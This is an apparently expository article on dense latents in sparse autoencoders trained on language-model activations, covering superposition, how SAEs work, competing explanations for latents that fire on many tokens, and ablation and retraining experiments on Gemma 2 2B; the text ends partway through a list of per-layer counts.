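# Dense latents in sparse autoencoders and whether a direction has one fixed meaning

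## Sparse autoencoders and the idea that each direction has one meaning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use SAEs because many of these vectors seem to stand for things a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has one such vector. Researchers usually give a latent a single label and expect it to hold in every text. But some latents are active on a tenth to a half of the text the model processes, and no short label seems to cover them. It is unclear what these latents are, or whether a vector's direction must have one fixed meaning.

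### Features, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the stream as the bottleneck between earlier layers and all later ones. Each layer contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so an error in one layer's output usually does little damage, while a large error in the stream itself spoils the model's predictions.

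The standard hypothesis about what the stream contains is that each feature (a property that the model represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets this out at length. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues add the condition that the meaning of a feature does not depend on the values of the other features. They call this decomposability and regard it as the most important condition of all.

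Features would be easiest to find if each one matched a single neuron. In some layers, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input value, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Even in layers that do, neurons mostly don't correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) notes that they prevent any concise explanation of what the network is doing.

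The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout along one also picks up a little of the others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small errors. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

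Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Orthogonal features produce them if the whole set is rotated relative to the neuron axes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by feature directions, not neurons. It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. This result helped persuade them to stop trying to build models whose neurons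 each have one meaning, and to extract features from a trained model instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. Given an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $M$ latent activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

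Row *i* of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent *i*, and it decides when the latent fires. Column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training usually minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the squared error measures how badly the SAE has rebuilt the activation, $S$ is a penalty for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The function $\sigma$ comes in three common forms:

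- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, with a separate learned threshold for each latent.

Latent activations are therefore never negative in practice, which matters for latents that come in opposite pairs.

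In a small example, the activation is $x = (2.0,\ 1.9,\ 2.3)$, and the SAE has five latents, no biases, and encoder vectors equal to its decoder vectors. Every latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5.

| Latent | Vector | Product with *x* | After ReLU | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
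| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.72 | 0 | 0 |

With JumpReLU, two latents remain active, and the reconstruction is 2.00 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.98 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.00, 1.79, 2.38), with a squared error of about 0.02. TopK with *K* = 2 gives the same answer. Plain ReLU leaves four latents active and has a larger error of about 0.05, because latent 4 overlaps with latent 1 and responds weakly to it. A trained ReLU SAE would lower its biases to turn off latent 4, but this would also shrink the values of the latents that should be active.

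Suppose latent 1 usually fires on French text and latent 2 on legal text. The equations don't guarantee the natural reading, that this token comes from a French legal document. They guarantee that latent 1 adds the same vector whenever it fires, but not that the model treats that vector as the same property each time.

Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Both papers call the units of the SAE "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model is thought to contain. The distinction matters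 here because dense latents may not match those features.

### The assumption of a fixed meaning

A latent is monosemantic if it has one meaning. Most work with SAEs relies on a stronger assumption, that each latent corresponds to the same property in every context. The latent is active whenever that property is present, and changing its activation affects the model's output as one would expect from that property. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call this the assumption of globally monosemantic directions. A latent whose meaning changes between documents would violate the assumption, but it could still look monosemantic to anyone who reads one document at a time. For example, it could mark only the plaintiff in a court report and only the sauce in a recipe.

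Bricken and colleagues wrote that a decomposition helps to interpret a network if people can describe when each feature is active in terms that make sense across a diverse dataset, and if the feature's downstream effects are consistent with that description. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the same work, contrasts features with neurons, whose activation "can mean different things in different contexts".

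Some latents come close to the standard. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and rises to 98% at high activation. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the concept is reliably present when a latent is active, which they call specificity, and whether the latent influences behaviour. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to the bridge in several languages and in images. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. They had labelled the latent using texts in which it was active, but intervened in conversations in which it was not, so the meaning carried over to new contexts. This is good evidence for these latents, but both teams chose them because they were easy to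 interpret, so it is little evidence about latents that are harder to interpret.

The main uses of SAEs all depend on the assumption that each direction has one meaning. In automated interpretation, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation, and a model then predicts the latent's activation on each token from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The passages come from unrelated documents. For the plaintiff-and-sauce latent, they would have nothing obvious in common, so the explanation would be vague or wrong even if the latent responded to something specific within each document.

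Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations during generation, and experimenters use the latent's label to predict the result. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active on functions that perform addition. When they clamped it to a high value while Claude worked out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3. The label was useful for predicting this result because the direction represented addition even in code that contained none. If the direction's meaning depended on the prompt, the same steering would have different results in different prompts, and experimenters could learn little about other prompts from a trial on one.

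Circuit analysis traces which latents influence later latents and treats the resulting graph as an explanation of how the model reached its output. That explanation can be false even when every arrow in the graph is correct, because a latent may represent something different from its label on the prompt being analyzed. The same problem affects monitoring. Templeton and colleagues report latents related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but an alarm based on one of them is useful only if the latent's activity means the same thing in deployment as it did in the texts used to label it.

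Shi and colleagues stress that an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the network uses that feature, so evidence about when a latent fires and evidence about what it does support claims of different strength.

### Activation density and the reports of 2024

The activation density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$\text{density}_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } f_i(x) > 0}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

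The densities of all the latents add up to L0. An SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100 has an average density of about 0.00076, so a latent with a density of 0.1 fires about 130 times as often as the average. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if its density is above 0.1. In early work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of whether an SAE was working, so they tracked the density of its latents as one of several guides.

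Dense latents became a topic of their own in 2024, when new kinds of SAE replaced the original ReLU design. That design penalised the L1 norm, the sum of the latent activations, so it penalised the size of activations as well as their number. This caused shrinkage, in which activations came out smaller than they should. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs avoid this problem. The Gated SAE does so by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. All three reconstruct activations more accurately than the ReLU design at the same L0.

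In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2024), a collection of preliminary notes, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly reported that TopK SAEs had more dense latents as a side effect. A TopK SAE with *K* = 50 had 261 latents active on more than 1% of tokens, and one with *K* = 20 had 54. A standard SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13, and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 8. At *K* = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed "largely uninterpretable". Some runs with higher values of *K* had latents active on 20% to 50% of tokens, with no clear explanation. Cunningham and Conerly found this worrying but not disqualifying. They saw no difference between the kinds of SAE in blind ratings of 100 latents, and they concluded that dense latents were pathological only at high L0, which could be avoided with the new methods.

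A month later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) reported much the same for Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead*, which introduced JumpReLU SAEs. They counted how often each latent fired over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Compared with Gated SAEs, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. With a 1% threshold, the difference between JumpReLU and Gated SAEs largely disappeared, so JumpReLU's excess was among the most frequent latents. The very frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than the others, but they became more interpretable as the SAE became sparser.

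They also pointed out that such latents made up under 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80. That small share can obscure how often they appear. Eighty latents that each fire on at least a tenth of all tokens would account for eight or more of the active latents on the average token, in SAEs where fewer than 100 are active at a time. Anyone who uses an SAE to explain a model's activations will therefore encounter them often. Cunningham and Conerly had also noted that dense latents have a larger than average effect on the reconstruction.

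Neither report established what dense latents were, and researchers began studying the question directly in 2025. Dense latents might be a by-product of training, a real signal that the model carries on a large share of tokens, or a mix of rarer features. Sun and colleagues worked mainly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most of the direct evidence since then has come from the same model. They found that some dense latents in its middle layers seemed to mark a different idea in each text, and they contrasted these with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, whose meaning stays the same.

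## Four explanations of a dense latent and what each predicts

A dense latent with no obvious label could be a training artifact, a generic direction, a context-dependent direction or a polysemantic mixture. Each explanation is useful only if some result would count against it, and a loose definition makes such a result hard to find. For example, "it tracks something abstract" fits almost any set of activations.

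### Definitions that could turn out false

A dense latent is a *training artifact* if its density comes only from the SAE's training procedure and the model has no corresponding signal on as large a share of tokens. The usual sparsity penalty is one possible cause. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a penalty on L0 controls only the average density of the latents. Four latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add 0.4 to L0, the same as one latent that fires on 37% and three that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error, the penalty does little to make training split it up.

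An SAE can also learn the directions along which the activations vary most instead of sparse features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports solutions with many dense latents in GPT-2 small, beginning around *K* = 256 and especially at *K* = 512. Cunningham and Conerly saw dense latents at *K* = 100, though in a different model, so solutions of this kind probably don't explain all dense latents. The artifact hypothesis is false if the activations contain a dense signal in the latent's direction regardless of the kind of SAE trained on them.

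A *generic direction* has one broad property or function that a person can state without knowing what the text is about. For example, it might represent the distance from the start of the sentence or make the model's next prediction less certain. The hypothesis that a latent has a given property or function is false if it doesn't predict the latent's activity or effect in new texts.

A *context-dependent direction* marks specific content in each text, and which content it marks depends on the text. A single rule must identify that content in every text. The rule can refer to a text's structure, such as its main topic or the second person it introduces, but it cannot list particular topics. This hypothesis is false if the same content activates the latent regardless of the surrounding text.

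A *polysemantic mixture* responds to a list of unrelated things, and the list is the same in every text. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, which would make them mixtures. A latent is not a mixture if things on its list stop activating it in other texts, or if a list drawn up from one set of texts doesn't predict its activity in another.

Mixtures of rare features need long lists to be dense. If *n* independent features each occur on a share *p* of tokens, at least one of them occurs on a share

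$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each feature in the mixture occurs on 1% of tokens, 11 features are enough to reach a density of 0.1. If each is as rare as an average latent (a density of about 0.00076 in the earlier example), the mixture needs 139 features, and someone who reads twenty passages from it will miss most of those features.

The hypotheses can overlap. For example, training may have combined real features into a mixture, which would make the mixture partly an artifact. The correct hypothesis may also differ between latents in the same SAE. Smith and colleagues think it possible that some dense latents are pathological and others legitimate.

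### Predictions

Most people start by reading the passages on which a latent is active, but a clear pattern within a narrow set of texts is weaker evidence than it looks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, an older language model. In Quora questions, one neuron seemed to respond to the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia passages, to dated historical events; and in novels, to people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

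This happens partly because sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction within one collection of texts tend to resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied whole sentences in large collections, not tokens in single documents. But the problem is likely to be at least as bad in a single document, which usually covers fewer topics. Even an artifact may seem to have a specific meaning within one text, so the fair comparison for a latent is a random direction in the same text.

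Explanations written by a language model have the same weakness. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could still get high explanation scores, so a high score doesn't rule out an artifact. A generic direction may also score poorly, because a latent that regulates the model's certainty may be active on tokens that have nothing visible in common.

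Steering tests a direction's effect. A generic direction should have the same broad effect in every text, while a context-dependent one should bring up whatever it marked in that text. A mixture adds the same combination of features everywhere, but its effects may be hard to distinguish from context dependence. If an experimenter adds a "sauce or plaintiff or bridge" direction to the activations in the middle of a court report, the surrounding text makes the plaintiff by far the most likely of the three to appear in the continuation. A mixture could therefore produce different and fitting content in each text. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to check whether the direction also raises the probability of the sauce, even if it never appears in the continuation.

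Retraining with another seed (a different random starting point) tests whether a latent is a stable unit. A direction that the model uses as a unit should reappear, while an arbitrary mixture may come back with different components. However, the baseline rate of recurrence is low. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B.

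Real features can also fail to reappear individually when an SAE is trained with a different seed. In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because each SAE learned different axes for the same plane. Dense latents may behave similarly. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the subspace they span is robust to the seed but the latents themselves are not. Failure to reappear is therefore poor evidence that a dense latent is an artifact.

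If a dense latent is a mixture of features, a wider dictionary should split it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows this in a toy model with two true features. An SAE with one latent mixes them, while an SAE with two latents recovers both perfectly, even when the features are correlated. A real model may have far more features than any SAE has latents, so doubling the width might not separate a mixture. Smith and colleagues also warn that a change in training can split a dense latent into several that are active less often but just as hard to interpret. A split therefore favours the mixture hypothesis only if the new latents are easier to interpret than the original.

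Generic and context-dependent directions should mostly stay dense in a wider dictionary. Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what a model's layers compute. They found plausible interpretations for six. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into sparser ones. Because these ten had stayed dense, they suspected that all of them had some interpretable role.

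The table collects the predictions. The toy example below explains the last row.

| Observation | Training artifact | Generic direction | Context-dependent direction | Polysemantic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active passages within one text | No clearer pattern than for a random direction | The broad property | One specific topic or entity | One or a few things from the list |
| Active passages across texts | No pattern | The same broad property | Unrelated content with the same role in each text | Unrelated content that recurs from text to text |
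| Explanation from one text, tested on that text | No better than for a random direction | Good, if the property is visible in the text | Good and specific | Good and specific |
| Explanation from many texts | Usually poor | Good, on the same condition | Poor if it names content; good if it names the role | Poor unless it gives the list |
| Steering | No more consistent than a random direction | The same broad effect everywhere | The content that the latent marked in that text | The same combination everywhere, though context may bring out one part |
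| Another seed | The latent may not return | The direction returns, or at least its subspace | The direction returns, or at least its subspace | The combination may change |
| Wider dictionary | Density depends on the training settings | Stays dense | Stays dense | Splits into its parts, if the dictionary is wide enough |
| Same sentence in another text | No definite prediction | No change if the property is the same | Changes with the role of the sentence's topic | No change |

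### A toy example and the sentence-transplant test

Pooled examples do little to distinguish the last two columns. The following example uses invented activations for one latent on three short documents, each with a main topic and a side topic.

| Document | Topic of the passage | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Town newsletter | Bridge repair (main) | 3.1 |
| Town newsletter | The choir (side) | 0 |
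| Recipe post | The sauce (main) | 2.8 |
| Recipe post | The cook's grandmother (side) | 0 |
| Court report | The plaintiff (main) | 3.3 |
| Court report | The judge (side) | 0 |

A context-dependent direction that marks each document's main topic would produce these numbers, and so would a mixture whose list includes bridges, sauces and plaintiffs. An explainer that sees only the newsletter will write "bridge repair" and predict the latent perfectly there. Across all six passages, the correlation between that explanation and the activations drops to about 0.45. With a hundred such documents, all on different topics, it would be about 0.07. An explainer that sees active passages from all three documents will write something vague. These results are the same under both hypotheses because the scores depend only on the texts and the activations, which are identical.

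More data helps distinguish a mixture from a context-dependent direction if topics recur. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that groups the texts that strongly activate a feature and has a language model label each group. A mixture should produce the same groups in a new sample, while a context-dependent direction should keep producing new ones. But a dense mixture may have over a hundred components, so new groups could keep appearing for a long time under either hypothesis. Looking only at active passages also leaves out the most useful cases, in which a sauce is mentioned but the latent doesn't activate.

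An experimenter can create those cases by moving a sentence into another document and comparing the latent's activity on the same tokens. This sentence-transplant test is derived from the definitions above and is not a published experiment. The values below are predictions for the invented latent.

| Sentence | Document | If a mixture | If context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sauce needs another ten minutes." | Recipe post (original) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
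| "The sauce needs another ten minutes." | Court report | 2.8 | 0 |
| "The choir meets on Tuesdays." | Town newsletter (original) | 0 | 0 |
| "The choir meets on Tuesdays." | Article about the choir | 0 | About 3 |

The choir sentence is needed because the latent might be inactive on any sentence that seems out of place. That would explain the zero for the sauce sentence in the court report, but not why the latent becomes active on the choir sentence in an article about the choir.

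In a real experiment, the sentence should have the same position in the text, since some latents track position, and the same meaning in both documents. A mixture might also include properties of whole documents, such as being a recipe, and would then also be inactive in the court report. Moving the sentence to a second recipe in which the sauce is a minor part can rule this out.

We should also expect some change in any latent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. The test therefore needs a comparison with latents whose meaning is well established, and a prediction, made in advance, of which sentences will start to activate the latent and which will stop.

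Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest published experiment, though not on SAE latents, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used yes/no questions to find a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers, then placed the same questions and answers after different conversations. The direction still separated the two kinds of answer on basic science questions. But after a conversation about whether the model is conscious, it reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", so that the factual answers lay on the non-factual side.

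This shows that the content along a direction can depend on the preceding text, but not that dense latents behave this way. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B model of the same family and small in the 4B model. Most of the evidence on dense latents comes from a 2B model, so a negative result in that model might not hold for larger ones.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) studied SAE latents by comparing short phrases, not longer passages. One latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". Another, for mentions of coffee, hardly depended on context, and the labels didn't indicate this difference. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model of images and text, and sorts latents by how much they depend on the surrounding image.

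### Role and content

Even if the transplant test favours context dependence, the latent could still be said to have one meaning, because "marks the main topic of the document" is a fixed rule. The latent would then be like a variable called `topic` in a computer program, which always has the same role but might hold "sauce" on one run and "plaintiff" on the next. A context-dependent direction is monosemantic if its meaning is its role, but not if its meaning is the content it marks.

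The role reading fits how an SAE works. A latent always adds the same vector, varying only in strength, so the rest of the model has to get information about which topic the latent is marking from elsewhere, such as other latents or earlier tokens.

Research on variable binding, or how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, gives some reason to expect such directions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding from earlier work that models represent the order of entities independently of what the entities are. For example, if a prompt lists the fruit in boxes A, B and C and then asks about box B, the model uses a representation of "second" to find the second fruit.

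The role reading can make the assumption of fixed meaning impossible to refute, because any pattern of activity is a fixed function of the text, even "bridges in newsletters, sauces in recipes and plaintiffs in court reports". A role is informative only if one can state it briefly, without listing content, and use it to predict activity in documents other than those it was found in.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that meets this requirement. A prompt contains two entities with one attribute each, followed by a question about one of them. The experimenters subtract the average activation for questions about the first entity and add the average for questions about the second. If these vectors stand for "first" and "second", the model should answer with the other entity's attribute. They calculate the averages from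 half of the entities and test them on the other half, so the intervention can't succeed just because the vectors encode particular names.

The methods in the prediction table differ in which of these two readings they test. Explanations based on short passages from many texts test for fixed content. Testing for a fixed role would require showing the explainer enough of each document to identify its main topic. Steering can test either reading. Comparing the output with the latent's examples from other texts tests for fixed content, and comparing it with examples from the same text, repeated over many texts, tests for a fixed role. A change in activity after a transplant is evidence against fixed content, but it supports a fixed role only if the experimenter predicted the change from that role. Retraining and wider dictionaries test whether the latent is a stable unit, so they don't help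 decide between the two readings.

Whether a latent needs fixed content or only a fixed role depends on its use. An alarm for deception needs fixed content, but a fixed role may be enough for tracing how a model answers a question about box B. Even a role can hold only in simple cases. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by position explains how models behave with two or three groups of entities but doesn't generalise to more, and proposes two other mechanisms to explain the remaining behaviour. If a latent seems to mark the main topic in documents with two topics, researchers need to repeat the test with five or ten.

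## Checking whether the density comes from the model or from training

The artifact explanation is worth checking first because there is little point in looking for a latent's meaning if its density comes only from training. An SAE's latents depend on both the activations and the training procedure, so researchers can separate the two effects by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Sun and colleagues changed the activations.

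### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last of its 26 layers, using 1 billion tokens of web text. They then measured how often each latent fired on 100 million tokens from another collection and picked out the dense ones. The vectors of these latents span a subspace of the 2,304-dimensional stream. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace, zeroing it means replacing each activation $x$ with

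$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

which has no component in the subspace and is otherwise unchanged. They trained a second SAE from scratch on these ablated activations. As a control, they trained a third after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did all this with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. The paper's introduction describes the result as "virtually no dense latents", and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that no new ones appeared.

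This is good evidence against the simplest artifact hypothesis, that SAE training produces some dense latents whatever the activations are. The second SAE used the same *K*, so it had as many active latents per token as the first but less to reconstruct with them. If dense latents only filled spare slots among the *K*, the second SAE should have had at least as many dense latents as the first. And if their directions were arbitrary, it could have learned new ones in the remaining two thousand or so dimensions.

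Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents reflect an intrinsic property of the residual stream. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the SAE needs something in that subspace to learn dense latents. It doesn't establish that what the SAE needs is a dense feature.

### Other causes that would give the same result

Suppose 50 independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, and their directions have a common component:

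$$d_i = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,v_i$$

where $u$ is the same for all 50 and the $v_i$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. An SAE without room for 50 separate latents could reduce its error with a single latent along $u$. At least one of the features is present on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of tokens, so this latent would be dense. Removing $u$ leaves only the $v_i$ parts, each still present on 1% of tokens, and a new SAE would have no reason to learn a dense latent. The result would look the same as if $u$ were a single dense feature.

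If the sparse features also tend to occur together, the SAE is even more likely to merge them. So the ablation is evidence against the artifact hypothesis, but it can't distinguish among the other three.

The subspace might also contain a constant. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations whose average, $\mu$, is large compared with their variation between inputs. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, the value that decides whether a latent with encoder vector $w$ fires is

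$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. In their example, one dimension always has a value near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to the total for every input, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires.

They tested this on artificial activations built from 100 known features in 50 dimensions, with five features present in each sample, so every feature had a density of 0.05. They added a constant to one dimension and measured the severity of this offset as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead (they never fired) after 2 million training steps. The SAEs had 100 latents and *K* = 5, so five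 of the 10 to 25 live latents had to fire on every sample. The live latents therefore had an average density of 0.2 to 0.5, even though every feature in the data had a density of only 0.05.

Subtracting $\mu$ before training checks for this problem directly. In the artificial data with $\gamma$ = 40, this brought the number of dead latents close to zero and raised the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest latents from 0.38 to 0.97. Ablating and retraining would not reveal the problem, because if the dense subspace contains $\mu$, removing that subspace also removes the constant, while removing other latents mostly leaves the constant in place.

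It is uncertain how much this matters for Gemma 2 2B. Simon and colleagues found the worst cases among protein and vision models. They found that subtracting the mean changed little in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, and they did not test Gemma. But Sun and colleagues found a group of latents in Gemma that activate very often and whose decoder vectors align with the SAE's decoder bias. That bias tends to learn the mean, so these latents may be partly reconstructing a constant.

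A constant probably doesn't explain most of the other dense latents, because they come in antipodal pairs. A constant would keep one latent of a pair always on and the other always off. If both are dense and they fire on different tokens, the activations along their direction must vary. Anyone can check this for a particular latent before training anything, by plotting the activations along its decoder vector.

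### Would a control matched for variance be stronger?

Sun and colleagues matched their control for the number of latents, but the dense latents probably account for much more of the variance than the control latents do. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, reports that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance in the residual stream. Removing them may therefore have left the second SAE with a much easier task than the third. Perhaps removing any subspace with that much variance would have made the dense latents disappear.

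A control that removes the same amount of variance from outside the dense subspace would settle this. It would probably need many more non-dense latents. But the span of a thousand random vectors in 2,304 dimensions contains, on average, about 43% of the squared length of any given direction, so the control would also erase much of the dense subspace. The experimenter should first make the non-dense vectors perpendicular to the dense subspace, then add them to the removed set until the variance matches. An exact match is impossible if there is too little variance outside the dense subspace.

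Training might also place dense latents along whichever directions have the most variance. This control wouldn't rule that out, because removing variance elsewhere leaves those directions intact. A better test would be to scale up the activations along some non-dense directions until their variance matches that of the dense ones. The features there would still be present on the same tokens, so if their latents became dense, high variance would be enough to cause density.

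The table shows how many dense latents each explanation predicts after retraining. The last three columns are proposals, not published results on dense latents.

| Cause of the density | Remove dense subspace | Remove equal number of other latents | Remove equal variance elsewhere | Subtract the mean | Enlarge other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dense signal | Few | Many | Many | Many | No increase |
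| Sparse features with a shared direction | Few | Many | Many | Many | No increase |
| A constant offset | Few | Many | Many | Few | No increase |
| The total variance to be reconstructed | Few | Many | Few | Many | Increase |
| High variance along a direction | Few | Many | Many | Many | Increase |

The two columns that Sun and colleagues tested are the same in every row. The variance-matched control would strengthen their conclusion, but only against the fourth explanation. None of the five changes distinguishes the first row from the second.

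There is already some evidence against the last row. At each layer, one antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the single direction with the most variance, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. But Sun and colleagues found that the other dense latents have little of their length in even the top five components. If density simply followed variance, more of them should point in these high-variance directions.

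Whitening offers another way to test the role of variance. It subtracts the mean and rescales the activations so that every principal direction has the same variance. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained matched pairs of SAEs with and without whitening, and the test would be to count the dense latents in such pairs. If a latent stays dense after whitening, high variance isn't the reason for its density. A disappearance is harder to interpret, because the latent may have represented a real dense signal. A latent that fires on a third of all tokens takes up one of the *K* places each time, and once its direction has no more variance than any other, the SAE may reconstruct the activations better by using those places for other latents.

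### Counts during training and across layers

Longer training is unlikely to remove dense latents. Sun and colleagues tracked their number in the SAEs from the ablation experiment and found that it stopped changing within about 100,000 steps. This is weak evidence about where dense latents come from, because an artifact that lowers the training loss would also persist. In the artificial data with a large constant, the distortion lasted for 2 million steps. Smith and colleagues removed most dense latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B by changing the sparsity penalty, so training does affect the count. The activations can contain a signal while the training objective determines whether the SAE represents it with one dense latent or many sparser ones.

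The number of dense latents also varies between layers. Sun and colleagues counted them in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using density thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

- In layers 0 to 4, the counts at the two lower thresholds spike in some layers, largely because of latents related to parts of speech. The counts at 0.2 and 0.3 have no such spikes, and the researchers put the difference down to variability in SAE training.
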